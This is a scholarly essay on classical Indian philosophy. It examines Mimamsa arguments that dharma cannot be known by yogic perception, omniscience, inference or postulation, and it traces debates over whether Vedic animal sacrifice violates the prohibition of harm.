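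The Mimamsaka brings up Kumarila's verse about hearing colours. Jayanta replies that the range of a sense differs from one creature to another: what lies in darkness is out of range for us but not for a cat. He does not mean that a sage tastes with his eyes, because each of the sage's senses could be superior in its own way. And he thinks that dharma differs from flavours and sounds. We know that sounds are outside the range of sight because we have had our eyes open and failed to see them. No Mimamsaka has ever observed a sage's perception at work and found that it missed dharma, so he has no grounds for calling dharma out of range. (By the same reasoning, he has no grounds for calling it within range.)

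Jayanta regards the objection that dharma is outside time as a technicality. He argues that people can tell that walking has the capacity to take them somewhere else, and that a sage might tell in the same way that the agnihotra has the capacity to bring heaven. This is a good reply to Kumarila in particular, who identified dharma with acts that are means to a good and so made it depend on something like a capacity. But people know what walking does because they have seen walkers arrive, so for the comparison to work, the sage would have to see the sacrificer arrive in heaven.

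If the Mimamsaka still can't accept superior eyes, Jayanta is willing to base his argument on the mind instead. The mind can think about anything, so Kumarila can't appeal to a fixed limit on its range. Jayanta says that with enough practice in meditation, even things the senses cannot reach become clear to it.

The Mimamsaka objects that practice has limits. A man who does nothing but practise jumping will eventually jump a few feet higher, but he will never leap over a mountain. Jayanta answers that the limit comes from what bodies are made of. Practice reduces the jumper's fat and phlegm, which makes him leaner and helps him jump, but he still has the same kind of body. In the mind, practice builds up dispositions that make insight possible, as daily exercises give a student skill in recitation and recall. Jayanta also compares the mind to gold, which becomes purer the longer it is in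 the furnace. He holds that partiality and prejudice cloud ordinary minds, and that once meditation has removed them, the mind can see everything.

This is probably Jayanta's most important argument, but it is not clear that his examples support it. A student's memory improves with practice, but not without limit, as far as anyone has observed. Gold does reach perfect purity, but purifying it only removes what is not gold. Someone could likewise accept that meditation removes prejudice and still ask why an unprejudiced mind should perceive the results of sacrifices.

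Jayanta's last argument is that even ordinary people sometimes perceive the future. A girl or a man suddenly thinks "my brother is coming home tomorrow", and the next day he comes. Jayanta calls this *pratibha*, intuition or insight. He says it counts as knowledge as long as it is connected with its object, the person does not doubt it, nothing later overturns it and its cause is not faulty. The Mimamsaka objects that tomorrow's visit cannot cause today's thought. Jayanta replies that the brother exists today and already has the property of being about to come. Only his presence in the house is missing. Perhaps the brother comes to mind because the person knows when he usually gets hungry, in which case the brother is the cause of the thought.

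Jayanta classes the awareness that a brother will come as perception because it does not explicitly involve a statement, a sign or a comparison. The mind acts as the sense organ, as it does when we judge that sugar is sweet. Against the rule that perception grasps only present things, he quotes a line, apparently from Kumarila, which says that when we see silver we see that it is durable, and durability already concerns the future. He argues that if ordinary people can perceive that a brother will come, sages can perceive what is to come and what people ought to do.

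The detail about the brother's hunger is awkward for Jayanta because it suggests that the person knows his brother's habits and has drawn a conclusion from them too quickly to notice. Kumarila discusses a similar case in the Shlokavarttika, where someone sees a distant fire and at once thinks of it as hot. He did not work this out step by step, but he did not see the heat either, since eyes do not detect heat. Kumarila would presumably say the same about the brother, and about anyone who watches a sacrifice and immediately feels that it is right. We can also find out whose intuitions are reliable by checking whether the brother turns up the next day, but nobody can check a sage's insight into heaven this way.

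### The lovesick man

To show how vivid a mental object can become, Jayanta mentions a lover who thinks about his beloved until she seems to be standing before him. He quotes Dharmakirti, who said that grief, longing and nightmares make people see things that never existed. The Mimamsaka objects that these people are deluded. Jayanta replies that he is comparing only the vividness. He says we reject the lover's vision because other experience contradicts it, but nothing contradicts the sage's vision of dharma.

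It is hard to see what could defeat a yogi's apparent perception of dharma, since the results of dharma come after death. But Kumarila cannot easily object to this, because he defends the Veda's injunctions partly on the ground that nothing defeats them. His better reply is that longing is a known source of error, and a yogi who badly wants to see the truth may be in much the same state as a lover who seems to see an absent beloved.

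Taber examines a formal proof that the Buddhist Ratnakirti built on the same example. He argues that any mental state practised attentively, continuously and for long enough can become vivid, like the lovesick man's image of a girl. The Buddha practised the Four Noble Truths in this way, so these central teachings about suffering, its cause, its end and the path to its end could become vivid to him. Because they concern all things, everything past, present and future could also become evident to him. Ratnakirti recognises that this proves only that such an experience is possible. To show that the Buddha had it, he points to the correctness of what the Buddha taught.

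Vachaspati Mishra, a Brahmanical critic, had already attacked an earlier version. He grants that contemplation can produce a vivid experience, but says it comes from the contemplation rather than from the object. Suppose someone sees smoke beyond a ridge, infers a fire, and meditates on it until he has a vivid image of the flames. When he climbs the ridge, the real fire will probably look quite different. Similarly, the Four Noble Truths mention everything only in a general way, so meditating on them does not let the Buddha perceive each particular thing.

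Ratnakirti says that nobody would meditate on a fire, since a man who is cold just walks towards it. He means a special kind of contemplation, on a real object, which destroys ignorance and so frees the mind from its usual limits of place and time. The lovesick man's brooding is not of this kind. Taber thinks this reply leaves Ratnakirti without a proof, because an inference needs an example that both sides accept, and the lovesick man was the example. Without him, the only possible examples are yogis, and whether they have had true visions through the right kind of contemplation is the point in dispute. Many people have also meditated for years without having the promised vision.

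Taber concludes that nobody can prove yogic perception possible by arguing from ordinary experience, and that nobody can prove it impossible either, though he thinks it very unlikely. The Mimamsakas have therefore shown only that we have no good reason to believe that anyone knows dharma unaided, whereas their argument needs the premise that no one does.

### Knowing an infinite number of things

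Mandana tried to show that omniscience is impossible in principle. He raised this while considering whether commands might come from an omniscient being instead of an authorless Veda. Such a being, he says, would have to learn things either one after another or all at once. It could not learn them one after another, because time has no beginning or end and the being would never finish.

Mandana then considers an omniscient person who knows everything at once. If this person doesn't know how much there is, his knowing everything is no different from his knowing only part of it. If he does know, the total is a definite amount, "this much", and whatever comes to a definite amount is not infinite. An opponent suggests that the person could know all things as they are without fixing their quantity. Mandana answers that one has not determined "all" until one has fixed the quantity.

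He also argues against Buddhists who held that a cognition contains images of its objects. He reasons that the images in a present cognition exist only now, cut off from past and future, and that there are only as many as have arisen, so they must be finite in number. This does not follow, because limiting when things exist does not limit how many there are, and Mandana himself seems to allow that there are infinitely many objects in space.

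The main argument has a similar problem. Mandana admits that we can speak of "all brahmins", because they share a distinguishing feature, but he denies that we can do this for an infinite collection. Yet "all even numbers" is infinite and still definite, because we can say of any number whether it belongs. Mandana could fairly reply that knowing the rule for even numbers is not the same as knowing each of them individually. That would be a good objection to Ratnakirti, who moves from truths about all things to knowledge of each one.

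Shantarakshita discussed omniscience at length in his Tattvasangraha, a compendium of philosophical disputes. *Is the Buddha just like a demon?* matches Kumarila's 45 and a half verses on the subject with a stretch of 138 there, most of which sets out the Mimamsa case. Shantarakshita also quotes two otherwise unknown critics, Samata and Yajnata. They asked who could get through the infinite things of past, present and future one by one, even in hundreds of years. He answers that the Buddhists don't believe in learning them one by one. A single moment of the Buddha's cognition covers everything there is to know. (He does also mention an alternative view on which going through them in sequence is possible.)

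Kamalashila, who wrote the commentary on this work, takes up the paradox about quantity. He attributes the objection to fellow Buddhists, and Kataoka finds no direct evidence that he had read Mandana. Kamalashila replies that someone who grasps everything need not also grasp where it ends. He says his opponents imagine knowledge as a cloth spread over pots, which has to reach the edge of the group. In his view, the Buddha knows the world as it is, and since the world has no limit, he knows it as limitless.

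The details depend on what a cognition is, and Kamalashila gives an answer for each of the two theories Buddhists held. If cognition does not take on the form of its object, the Buddha simply apprehends whatever exists as existing. But then nothing in the cognition would distinguish blue from yellow, or what people should pursue from what they should avoid. Kamalashila accepts that the first moment of omniscience is an awareness of everything together. He says that different things still appear in it with their own natures, and that a second, reflective cognition then distinguishes them. This would also explain how someone who contemplates the whole world could then teach one particular thing.

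If cognition does take on the form of its object, a single cognition can contain infinitely many forms. These forms are not ultimately real, but Kamalashila argues that the Buddha is not deceived, because he knows they are unreal. Reflection afterwards determines that what appeared is infinite. It excludes only what did not appear, and there is nothing that did not appear.

Kamalashila seems right that one can grasp all of something without grasping a limit to it. As Kataoka notes, however, Kamalashila does not say here what makes an infinite collection an "all". In any case, he defends the idea of omniscience only against the charge of contradiction, which does not establish that anyone has ever been omniscient.

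### What a teacher needs to know

Dharmakirti thought much of this was unnecessary. He says a spiritual authority is someone who knows what people should pursue and avoid, and how to do so. He asks what use it would be if the teacher knew the number of insects in the world, and says that if seeing a long way made someone an authority, we should worship vultures.

This smaller claim avoids Mandana's paradox, because the teacher no longer has to know an infinite number of things. But it makes little difference to Kumarila, who says in a verse preserved by Shantarakshita that he denies only that any man knows dharma, and that nobody need stop a man from knowing everything else. What people should pursue and avoid is exactly what he says they can't perceive. Taber also doubts that the claim is much smaller. To know which actions lead to good results in later lives, the Buddha would have had to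 see the actions and their results across the past and the future.

Dharmakirti's answer to the problem of the lovesick man makes his position even more modest. He knew that Buddhist meditators who contemplate corpses come to see vivid corpses that are not there, so he did not accept vividness as a sign of truth. He counted yogic perception as knowledge only if it is reliable, and Taber takes this to mean that some other means of knowledge, in particular reasoning, must establish its object. On that view, a yogi may come to see the Four Noble Truths more clearly than someone who has only been persuaded of them, but our evidence that they are true must come from reasoning rather than from his vision. Kumarila denied that reasoning could give knowledge of dharma either.

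## Why inference is said not to reach dharma

The Vrittikara extended Jaimini's argument against perception to inference, arguing that inference depends on perception. In the Shlokavarttika's chapter on aphorism 1.1.4, Kumarila takes this dependence to be why Jaimini did not mention inference himself. Dixit (1983), in *Slokavartika a Study*, doubts that Kumarila understood Jaimini's intentions. Either way, Kumarila had to explain how inference depends on perception.

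An opponent in the chapter denies that inference depends on perception. He argues that a man who infers a fire isn't perceiving it, and that if he were, he wouldn't need the smoke. He adds that the Veda also depends on perception, since people have to hear it. Kumarila replies that inference would be impossible without perception. This alone doesn't distinguish inference from the Veda, because nobody could learn from the recited Veda without hearing it either. But Kumarila bases his argument on the requirement that someone who infers fire from smoke must have come across fire before. A student of the Veda hears only the words, and he need not have watched anyone enter heaven to learn about it from them.

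### The missing example

In verses 96–99, Kumarila applies it to dharma. People learn a pervasion by observing the sign together with the thing inferred. Nobody observes dharma, so nobody can learn in this way which signs go with it.

Suppose a man tries to prove that the agnihotra leads to heaven, using the five steps of the inference about the hill:

1. The agnihotra leads to heaven;
2. because it is an offering into fire;
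3. whatever is an offering into fire leads to heaven, as in the case of ...;
4. the agnihotra is an offering into fire;
5. therefore it leads to heaven.

Anyone who watches the rite can confirm the second and fourth steps. He cannot complete the third because he has no example to take the place of the kitchen. Another sacrifice cannot serve as the example, since nobody has seen its performer in heaven either. Without an example he cannot learn the pervasion, and without the pervasion the offering is not a sign of anything. He can infer the unseen fire on the hill because he has seen other fires, but he has never seen anyone reach heaven by any means.

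He could try a different sign. If he says "because it is the agnihotra", his sign belongs only to the subject of the inference, which is the fault Kumarila found with audibility. If he says "because it is an action, like ploughing", he has an example, but ploughing shows only that some actions have results. It leads to grain, and nobody has seen it lead to heaven. He could also say "because the Veda enjoins it for the sake of heaven". A Mimamsaka would agree that whatever the Veda enjoins for that purpose leads there, but he knows this only because he trusts the Veda. Kumarila says in verse 110 that if an inference rests on scripture, scripture is the real means of knowledge.

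The Kariri looks more promising, because anyone can see whether it rains afterwards. If rain regularly followed the rite and came less readily without it, an observer could learn the connection without the Veda. By Shabara's test of the lamp, however, the Kariri would then be ordinary work, like ploughing. This is slightly awkward for the school, since the more visibly a rite works, the less anyone needs the Veda to recommend it. The Kariri still doesn't support the inference about heaven. A man who had seen a hundred successful Kariris would know that a rite can bring rain, but he would have no example of a rite that brought someone to heaven.

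Someone might instead reason forwards, from the sacrifice as a cause to heaven as its effect. Dharmakirti allowed such inferences when the complete set of causes is present. Kumarila himself compares sacrificing with farming for a harvest, and an experienced farmer with good seed, wet soil and enough sun can reasonably expect a crop. But the farmer knows which conditions matter because he has seen crops fail without them. Yoshimizu points out that nobody can show in this way that a sacrifice is the complete cause of heaven, since nobody can observe how it produces its result.

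Kumarila's standard of evidence for a general rule can be met. In his chapter on postulation (the source of knowledge called "presumption" above), he considers the objection that nobody can say one thing *never* occurs without another unless he has examined every case. Kumarila replies that he claims only that the one *has not been found* without the other. Dixit thinks that Kumarila comes close to the correct view of generalisation here, if only vaguely. By this standard, a few kitchens and campfires might be enough to establish the rule about smoke, provided no counterexample turns up. The argument about dharma therefore does not need the general scepticism of the Charvakas. A person with too few observations of smoke and fire can make more, but he has never observed an act leading to heaven and has no way to do so.

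### The regress

Kumarila argues that if the reasoner tried to learn the pervasion by a second inference instead of by observation, he would also have to know beforehand that inference's own sign, thing inferred and pervasion.

The man needs the rule that all offerings into fire lead to heaven. He could derive it from a wider rule, for example that all gifts to the gods lead to heaven, if every offering into fire is a gift to the gods. But then he has to know the wider rule, and if he derives that from a still wider rule about generous acts, he has to know that one too. Every rule in the series is about what leads to heaven, and he has never observed anything leading there. He can infer a narrower rule from a wider one, or a particular case from a rule, but only if he already knows some rule about what leads to heaven.

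In verse 98 Kumarila adds that people cannot learn what a thing is from inference. A man who infers fire on the hill knows what fire is because he has seen it before. If he had never come across fire, at best he could conclude that the hill has "whatever goes with smoke". Similarly, someone who knew dharma only by inference would know that the agnihotra has a certain property, but not what that property is.

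This second point is less secure than the regress. People often learn about a thing they have never met by working out what it does. Urbain Le Verrier calculated Neptune's position from irregularities in the motion of Uranus, and in 1846 astronomers found the planet close to where he had said it would be. He had inferred quite specific things about an object nobody had identified. Kumarila could answer that Le Verrier already knew what planets were and had a law of gravitation that people had tested on the visible ones. He could use the law to work out how a body of a certain mass in a certain place would pull on Uranus. To do the same for dharma, a reasoner would need a law relating acts to their results after death, so the problem of the missing pervasion returns. The example still shows that Kumarila should not say that inference can never supply a specific character, because it can if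 the reasoner has a sufficiently specific rule.

### Comparison and postulation

Kumarila deals with comparison in a single verse. On the Mimamsa account, a man who knows cows and then sees a wild ox in the forest learns by comparison that the cow at home resembles the ox. To notice the similarity, he must have observed both animals. Nobody has observed an act's property of leading to heaven, so nobody can notice that two acts are alike in having it.

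Someone who had learned from the Veda that the agnihotra leads to heaven might notice that another rite is similar and guess that it has the same result. But his knowledge of the agnihotra would come from the Veda, and his conclusion about the other rite would still be a guess. If a priest told this person that the two rites were alike, Kumarila would not count that as comparison. In the popular version of the ox story, a townsman asks what the wild ox is like and a forest-dweller replies that it is like a cow. Dixit reports that Kumarila classes this as verbal testimony, not comparison.

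Postulation (*arthapatti*) is much harder to exclude, because the Mimamsakas regularly use it to establish things that nobody can perceive. For example, Devadatta is fat and does not eat during the day, so he must eat at night. Similarly, fire burns things, so it must have a capacity to burn, although nobody sees that capacity. Postulation therefore seems able to establish dharma despite the missing pervasion.

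Kumarila insists that postulation is not a kind of inference. He argues in verses 48–49 of the chapter on postulation that a pervasion requires both the sign and the thing inferred to be observable. A capacity is not observable, so it can never be inferred. Dixit notices that this restriction is new. Elsewhere Kumarila describes a good sign as one whose presence necessitates that of the thing inferred. By that description, burning would be a good sign of a capacity to burn. Dixit also argues that pervasion connects the facts in a postulation just as it does in an inference. This seems right about the absent Devadatta, at least. "Any living man who is not at home is somewhere else" looks like a general rule, and the conclusion about Devadatta follows from it.

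If Dixit is right, Kumarila has two options. He can say that postulation is inference and does establish unseen capacities, which means that inference sometimes reaches things nobody could observe. Or he can say that no reasoning reaches such things, but then he loses both the capacities and apurva, the unseen link between a sacrifice and heaven. He can hardly accept that loss, but he can accept the first option, provided he has some reason other than unobservability for denying that reasoning can reveal dharma.

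Postulation needs a known fact that would be puzzling unless the agnihotra led to heaven, and watching the rite does not supply one. An observer sees the priest put the curds into the fire and the fire consume them, and heaven would not help to explain either event. The Veda's promise of heaven could serve as the puzzling fact, as it does in the postulation of apurva, but then the reasoning begins from the Veda. Reaching dharma by postulation alone would require a puzzling fact from another source.

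### Unequal fortunes

Kumarila's opponent infers dharma from the fact that some people do well and others badly for no apparent reason. Suppose two brothers inherit equal shares of the same field and work equally hard, but one becomes rich and the other poor. Different results must have different causes, and since no difference is visible, there must be an unseen one. The opponent concludes that the rich brother had acquired merit through some earlier act, and that people can therefore know about dharma without the Veda.

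Kumarila presents this as postulation and then says that calling it an inference would not improve it. As an inference, it relies on a general pattern, a type of reasoning Shabara already accepted. For example, Devadatta gets from one place to another by moving, so the sun, which is in different places at different times of day, must also move, though nobody sees it moving. Other Brahmanical philosophers used general patterns to infer things of a kind that nobody ever observes. They argued that cutting is an act and needs an instrument, such as an axe, so seeing, which is also an act, must need an instrument too. They concluded that there is an imperceptible faculty of sight.

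The opponent's argument about the brothers uses the rule that different effects have different causes, which he can support with as many examples as he likes. He does not claim to have seen merit and wealth together, so the argument can't be dismissed on the ground that nobody has observed merit. Kumarila would also find it difficult to reject the rule. According to Yoshimizu, Kumarila says in the Tantravarttika that an observed effect must have a cause that conforms to it, and uses this principle to infer lost Vedic injunctions from existing customs.

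The opponent's factual claim is easier to doubt. Two brothers who started out equal may still have had different luck with the weather or with moneylenders, and it takes a lot of checking to establish that there was no visible difference. Another possible explanation, that some people are rich by nature and others poor, would not account for a man who is rich at thirty and poor at fifty, since his nature presumably stayed the same.

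In his main reply, Kumarila grants that there is an unseen cause but asks what use it is to know this. In verses 106–107, he asks whether sacrifice brings pain and slaughter brings pleasure, or the other way round, and which acts lead to heaven and which to children. The fortunes of the two brothers don't settle any of these questions. (Some people thought the victim's suffering settled the one about slaughter, and Kumarila argues against them separately.) Without definite answers, a person has no reason to choose one act over another. Similarly, someone who falls ill after a feast can be sure that something made him ill without knowing which dish to avoid.

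The opponent's argument shows at most that some unseen cause explains why one brother is rich and the other is not. The opponent confuses this with the conclusion that a particular act produces a particular result. To know about the agnihotra, the opponent needs to show that it leads to heaven, which does not follow from one brother's wealth.

Even the first conclusion falls short of what the opponent wants to prove, because the unseen cause need not be merit. It might be the influence of a planet or the whim of a god. To show that the cause was something the rich brother did earlier, the opponent has to make a further assumption, perhaps that people get what they deserve. He can't learn this from the distribution of wealth, which needed explaining because it looked unfair.

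A king could in principle try to close the gap between the two conclusions by keeping records of who sacrifices and who prospers. After fifty years his officials might find that one rite was followed by wealth more often than another, but this would be evidence only about results in the present life. The opponent has traced the brothers' fortunes to acts that nobody can identify, and believers in rebirth generally place at least some of these in earlier lives. The officials would therefore have to match each baby with the dead person whose acts it was now benefiting from. If they could do that reliably, they would have a sign, a result and a series of examples, and Kumarila's argument would be seriously weakened. His argument therefore relies on his earlier claim that no sage can see such things, because a sage who remembered everyone's previous lives could match them for the officials.

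### Whether the argument blocks only the specific conclusion

The opponent suggests, as a compromise, that postulation establishes that good fortune has some unseen cause and the Veda then identifies it, so people know dharma through both sources together. Kumarila rejects this in verse 109, arguing that anyone who learns from the Veda that the agnihotra leads to heaven thereby learns that something does, so postulation adds nothing.

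This shows that a person who has the Veda doesn't need the postulation, but not that a person without the Veda learns nothing from the postulation. Suppose a man hears footsteps upstairs and works out that somebody is there, and then his wife tells him that it is Devadatta. Her statement includes what he had worked out, but he knew it before she spoke. Likewise, if the argument from unequal fortunes is sound, people who have never heard of the Veda can know that unseen causes affect how well they do. According to Dixit, Kumarila is forced to concede that some such postulation is possible, and then leaves it to the Veda to specify what has been postulated.

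So the argument blocks only the second conclusion. Whether this damages the Mimamsa claim depends on what dharma is. Kumarila applies the word to particular acts and substances, so someone who knows only that some unseen cause exists can't identify anything that is dharma, and doesn't know dharma in the sense that matters. The damage is greater if dharma is a quality of the self, as the Vaisheshikas hold, because the unseen cause might then be dharma itself, and that person would have learned by inference that it exists.

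However, even the Vaisheshikas do not claim to have worked out by reasoning which acts produce dharma. In the text that Jha translates, Prashastapada leaves that question to the Veda and to smriti, the "remembered" works of human authors, such as law codes.

### "Is" and "ought"

Kumarila's argument resembles a famous one drawn from David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume complained that writers on morals move from statements about what is the case to statements about what people ought to do without explaining the step. Philosophers often take him to have shown that no "ought" follows from premises that contain only "is".

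Hume and Kumarila both argue that reasoning can reach a certain kind of conclusion only from a certain kind of premise. For Hume the premise must contain an "ought", and for Kumarila it must connect some sign with dharma. Once such a premise is available, people can infer much more from it. Kumarila notes that nobody can perform a sacrifice without growing crops for the offerings and earning money to pay the priests, though the text of the sacrifice prescribes neither. A man who has learned from the Veda that he should sacrifice can infer that he should earn the money.

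Immanuel Kant's argument against false promises seems to derive a duty by reasoning alone, but Kumarila could say that it draws out a duty already present in the concept of a promise. Kant argues that if everyone made false promises, nobody would believe a promise and there would be none left to make, so a man who makes one could not want everybody to do the same. This argument relies on the concept of a promise, and a promise is already something that one ought to keep. A person who did not understand this would hear only sounds when somebody made a promise.

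Kumarila's argument differs from Hume's in an important respect. The sentence that Kumarila says nobody can infer, "the agnihotra leads to heaven", is itself an "is" statement about cause and effect. If a sacrificer's friends could follow him to heaven and come back to report, they would have the example they need, and Kumarila's objection would disappear. Hume could accept their report and still ask why anyone ought to go to heaven. His objection would remain even for someone who had observed everything, because it doesn't depend, as Kumarila's does, on the limits of what people can observe.

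Hume's question poses little difficulty for Kumarila, because he assumes that the sacrificer wants heaven. In Yoshimizu's account of the Tuptika, a man who hears "one who desires heaven should sacrifice" may at first respond to the verb and feel an unconditional duty to sacrifice. When he then attends to the words about desiring heaven, reaching heaven becomes his aim and the sense of unconditional duty gives way. The question is even less of a problem for Mandana, who holds that a command is itself a statement that an act is a means to a goal. Both thinkers need a source of knowledge about an unseen causal connection, but they don't need it to establish a special realm of obligation.

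Prabhakara is much closer to Hume. He holds that an obligation is distinct from the act and from its result, so a complete list of the results of every sacrifice would still not include the obligation. *A History of Indian Philosophy Volume 2* describes a Vedic injunction as a law that people must obey for its own sake, and says that the command carries a sense of "oughtness" (*kartavyata*). This description suits Prabhakara better than Kumarila. It also gives Prabhakara's followers an argument against inference that would hold even if the friends returned from heaven.

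Hume's point can also be turned against the Veda. The Veda contains the sentence "one who desires heaven should sacrifice", but no obligation follows from that fact without a further premise about the text's authority. The Mimamsakas would reply that a student's understanding of the sentence is itself his knowledge of what he should do, and that he does not infer his duty from the fact that the sentence exists. They can't give up this reply, because their whole case requires testimony to be a source of knowledge separate from inference.

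## Whether harm and benefit reveal right and wrong

Kumarila asked whether slaughter brings pain or pleasure to the person who does it, and he thought observing people's fortunes could not settle the question. Many Indians would have said the answer is obvious, because someone who makes an animal suffer by killing it will suffer in turn, just as someone who feeds the hungry will one day eat well. If this is right, anyone can discover a good part of dharma by noticing whether actions hurt or help others.

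It would also follow that Vedic priests regularly did wrong. The jyotishtoma, which a man performs to reach heaven, includes killing an animal for the gods Agni and Soma. According to Andrijanić's *Rasprave o obrednome pozljeđivanju životinja u indijskoj filozofiji* (2025), the priests at a king's horse sacrifice killed 349 other animals along with the horse.

The priests themselves seem to have been uneasy about killing the animals. In the earliest period they beheaded the victim at a post. Later one man, whom they called the "pacifier", suffocated it outside the sacrificial ground while the others looked away. At one rite they told the animal that it was not really dying but going to the gods. One Vedic story is even based on the principle that killers suffer what they inflict. Bhrigu visits the other world and sees one man devouring another. His father Varuna explains that the man being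 eaten used to kill and eat animals, and that the man eating him was one of them.

Halbfass (1991), in *Vedic Apologetics, Ritual Killing, and the Foundations of Ethics*, read Kumarila's defence of sacrifice as a theory of how people know right from wrong. Earlier studies of Kumarila's branch of Mimamsa had concentrated on knowledge, metaphysics and language. A critic in *History of Vegetarianism in India* argues, against Halbfass, that the ritualists themselves developed the moral concern over killing, and points out that an Upanishadic doctrine about rebirth that Halbfass quotes arose in their circle. If the critic is right, Kumarila was answering an old doubt within his own tradition as well as the Buddhists and Jains.

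### The killer's later pain

Set out in five steps, the inference against sacrifice is:

1. The sacrificer will suffer for killing the goat;
2. because he causes a living being pain;
3. whoever causes a living being pain will suffer for it, as a butcher will;
4. the sacrificer causes such pain;
5. therefore he will suffer for it.

This inference looks better than the one from the agnihotra to heaven because its third step has an example. Jains argued similarly that killing at a sacrifice must earn demerit, since it destroys life as killing elsewhere does.

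Kumarila replies that the victim's pain is not a sign of pain in the killer. Anyone who watches a butcher at work sees that the animal is in pain and the butcher is not, and the butcher may even be pleased. The opponent predicts that the killer will suffer in another life, but nobody can observe that suffering.

Kumarila accepts that the butcher will suffer, but he holds that people know this from the Veda's prohibition of harm and could not have worked it out from the animal's pain. In verse 221 of the codana chapter, as Andrijanić reports it, he says that an act is sinful because it goes against a prohibition, not because it hurts. In verse 229 he says that good acts are good because the Veda enjoins them, not because they please anyone.

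The butcher both causes pain and breaks a prohibition, so his case cannot show which of the two will make him suffer. Similarly, if every patient who took a medicine also stayed in bed, their recovery would not show that the medicine worked. To separate the two, the opponent would need a case of painful killing that breaks no prohibition and still makes the killer suffer. The sacrifice might be such a case, but the dispute is about whether the sacrificer suffers.

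The Buddhist Bhavya argued more subtly that since sacrificers expect a gift to bring the giver something good, they should also expect killing to harm the killer. This is a problem for a sacrificer who thinks generosity is rewarded because it helps people, but not for Kumarila, who would say that his only basis for knowing that gifts are rewarded is that scripture enjoins giving.

An opponent could still insist that killing is the same act wherever it happens. In verses 252–258 Kumarila answers that the value of an act depends on its context. Liquor is sinful for a brahmin but not for members of other classes. The agnihotra bears fruit in the morning and the evening, but not at noon. The same food can be medicine for a starving man and poison for a fat one. A Buddhist would have to accept only the last example, and it shows less than Kumarila wants. A doctor can see what the food does to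 each man, but nobody can see that killing becomes harmless at an altar. Still, the example shows that one cannot simply carry a result over from one setting to another, as the opponent does.

### The teacher's wife

Kumarila also argues that the rule about harm and benefit leads to wrong conclusions. In verses 236–237 he considers a Vedic student who sleeps with his teacher's wife. The student gives her pleasure, so by the opponent's rule he should earn merit, at least if the teacher never finds out. But under Brahmanical law this is among the worst sins.

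Another example is drinking liquor. The drinker enjoys himself and it is hard to identify anybody who is harmed, yet drinking is a sin. Similarly, the Veda enjoins muttering a prayer, although this neither helps nor hurts anyone else. The opponent's rule therefore cannot be used to determine whether either act is right or wrong.

These examples persuade only people who already accept that the acts are wrong. A Charvaka could reply that there is nothing wrong with a drink, but a Buddhist can't reasonably say so, because intoxicants and sexual misconduct are among the five things that Buddhists undertake to avoid. He must therefore explain to Kumarila how he knows that they are wrong.

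It is less clear that the examples refute the inference about the goat. The opponent needs only the rule that acts which cause others pain are wrong. A drink that is wrong but hurts nobody is consistent with this rule, just as the red-hot iron ball that gives off no smoke is consistent with the rule that where there is smoke, there is fire. The student's affair refutes only the rule that whatever pleases others is right.

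Kumarila can reply that the opponent derived the rule about pain from a general law that people get back what they give, which covers pleasure as well as pain. If the law fails for the student, the opponent cannot justifiably rely on it for the sacrificer. He could keep only the half about pain, but he would then need separate evidence for it. The obvious evidence would be killers who have suffered for their killing in a later life, and nobody has observed any.

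### "Do not harm any being"

Kumarila's defence of sacrifice depends on his claim that the prohibition of harm does not cover it. This is not obvious from the wording, which forbids harming any living being and so seems to include a sacrificial goat.

All sides quote this sentence, but Andrijanić says it does not appear in Vedic literature. He reports the Indologist Jan Houben's suggestion that somebody adapted it from the end of the Chandogya Upanishad. That passage promises the world of Brahman to a man who harms no creature "except at holy places", meaning places of sacrifice. If Houben is right, the original already made an exception for sacrifice, and the problem philosophers debated for centuries arose because the quotation left that exception out.

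The simplest solution is that a specific rule overrides a general one. Shankara, the eighth-century Vedanta philosopher, took this view, treating the command to perform the jyotishtoma as an exception to the rule against harm. Freschi (2025), in *On sacrificial violence*, explains that the Mimamsakas could not use this solution because of the Shyena, the rite for killing an enemy. The Veda also commands a man practising sorcery to sacrifice with the Shyena. This command is more specific than the prohibition too, so by the same reasoning a man would be free to kill his enemy with the rite, but all Mimamsakas agree that nobody should perform it.

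The Mimamsakas also had to explain why the Veda describes a rite meant to harm, such as the Shyena, and why the rite is not dharma when a Vedic injunction makes it known. Shabara answers that the word *artha* in Jaimini's definition of dharma excludes rites that aim at harm. Kumarila develops this answer in verses 201–231 by distinguishing the performance of a rite from its result. The Veda enjoins the performance of the Shyena but not the enemy's death, which the performer already wants. The prohibition of harm applies to that death as it would to any other killing, but it does not apply to the performance, even though priests kill animals during it.

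On this account, the Veda gives a man accurate instructions for killing his enemy and separately forbids him to kill anyone. A book on chemistry can explain how to make a poison without recommending murder. The comparison fits Mandana's view best, since he would read the command as "the Shyena is a means of killing an enemy". That statement can be true without giving anyone a reason to perform the rite.

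The Shyena is harder for Prabhakara. If wanting rain obliges a man to perform the Kariri, wanting his enemy dead would seem to oblige him to perform the Shyena. Prabhakara distinguishes what a person does for his own ends from what he does for the sake of the rite. The prohibition of harm governs personal ends, including the enemy's death. The sacrificer at the jyotishtoma also has a personal end, heaven, but he kills the goat only because the rite requires it. Shalikanatha adds that a sacrificer must judge for himself whether the result is a proper human aim. Heaven is, but the wish for an enemy's death comes from passion. Unless the sacrificer bases this judgement on the prohibition, it has a larger role than one might expect in a school that says people learn what to do only from the Veda.

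Freschi explains the Mimamsa solution in terms of instruments and results. The prohibition covers violence that is part of the result, but not violence that is only part of the instrument. This seems to excuse a robber who beats a man up only to get his wallet. Freschi answers that the robber wants his victim unable to resist, so the violence is part of the result he wants.

The trouble with this answer is that the sacrificer also wants the goat dead, since he cannot complete the rite with a live one. A safer answer is that the Veda enjoins the killing of the goat but not the robbery or the enemy's death. But this is close to Shankara's solution. One could say that each command overrides the prohibition only for what it enjoins, so the Shyena would pose no special difficulty.

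### A spark of pain in heaven

The Samkhya school accepted the Veda, so its objection to animal sacrifice rests on Vedic rules and not on an inference from the goat's pain. In *Tattva Kaumudi*, Vachaspati Mishra argues that one rule can set aside another only if they contradict each other, and that the prohibition on killing and the command to sacrifice do not. The prohibition means that killing produces sin and later pain, and the command means that the killing is necessary for the rite. Both can be true, so a man who sacrifices will reach heaven and will also have to bear "the spark of the fire of pain" there.

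Freschi (2021), in *Sāṅkhya on śyena*, describes a harsher Samkhya view, as presented by the later Vedanta author Venkatanatha. On this view, the Veda's commands need not form a consistent whole. Prohibitions apply without restriction and invalidate any command that conflicts with them. No good result can compensate for the bad karma of breaking a prohibition, so people should perform neither the Shyena nor the sacrifice to Agni and Soma.

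Vachaspati's version is harder for Kumarila because it leaves every Vedic sentence true. Vachaspati asks him only to take the word "any" in "any living being" literally, not to trust an inference or give up the promise of heaven. The examples about liquor and the teacher's wife don't help here, because both philosophers agree that people learn about sin from prohibitions but disagree about how far one prohibition extends.

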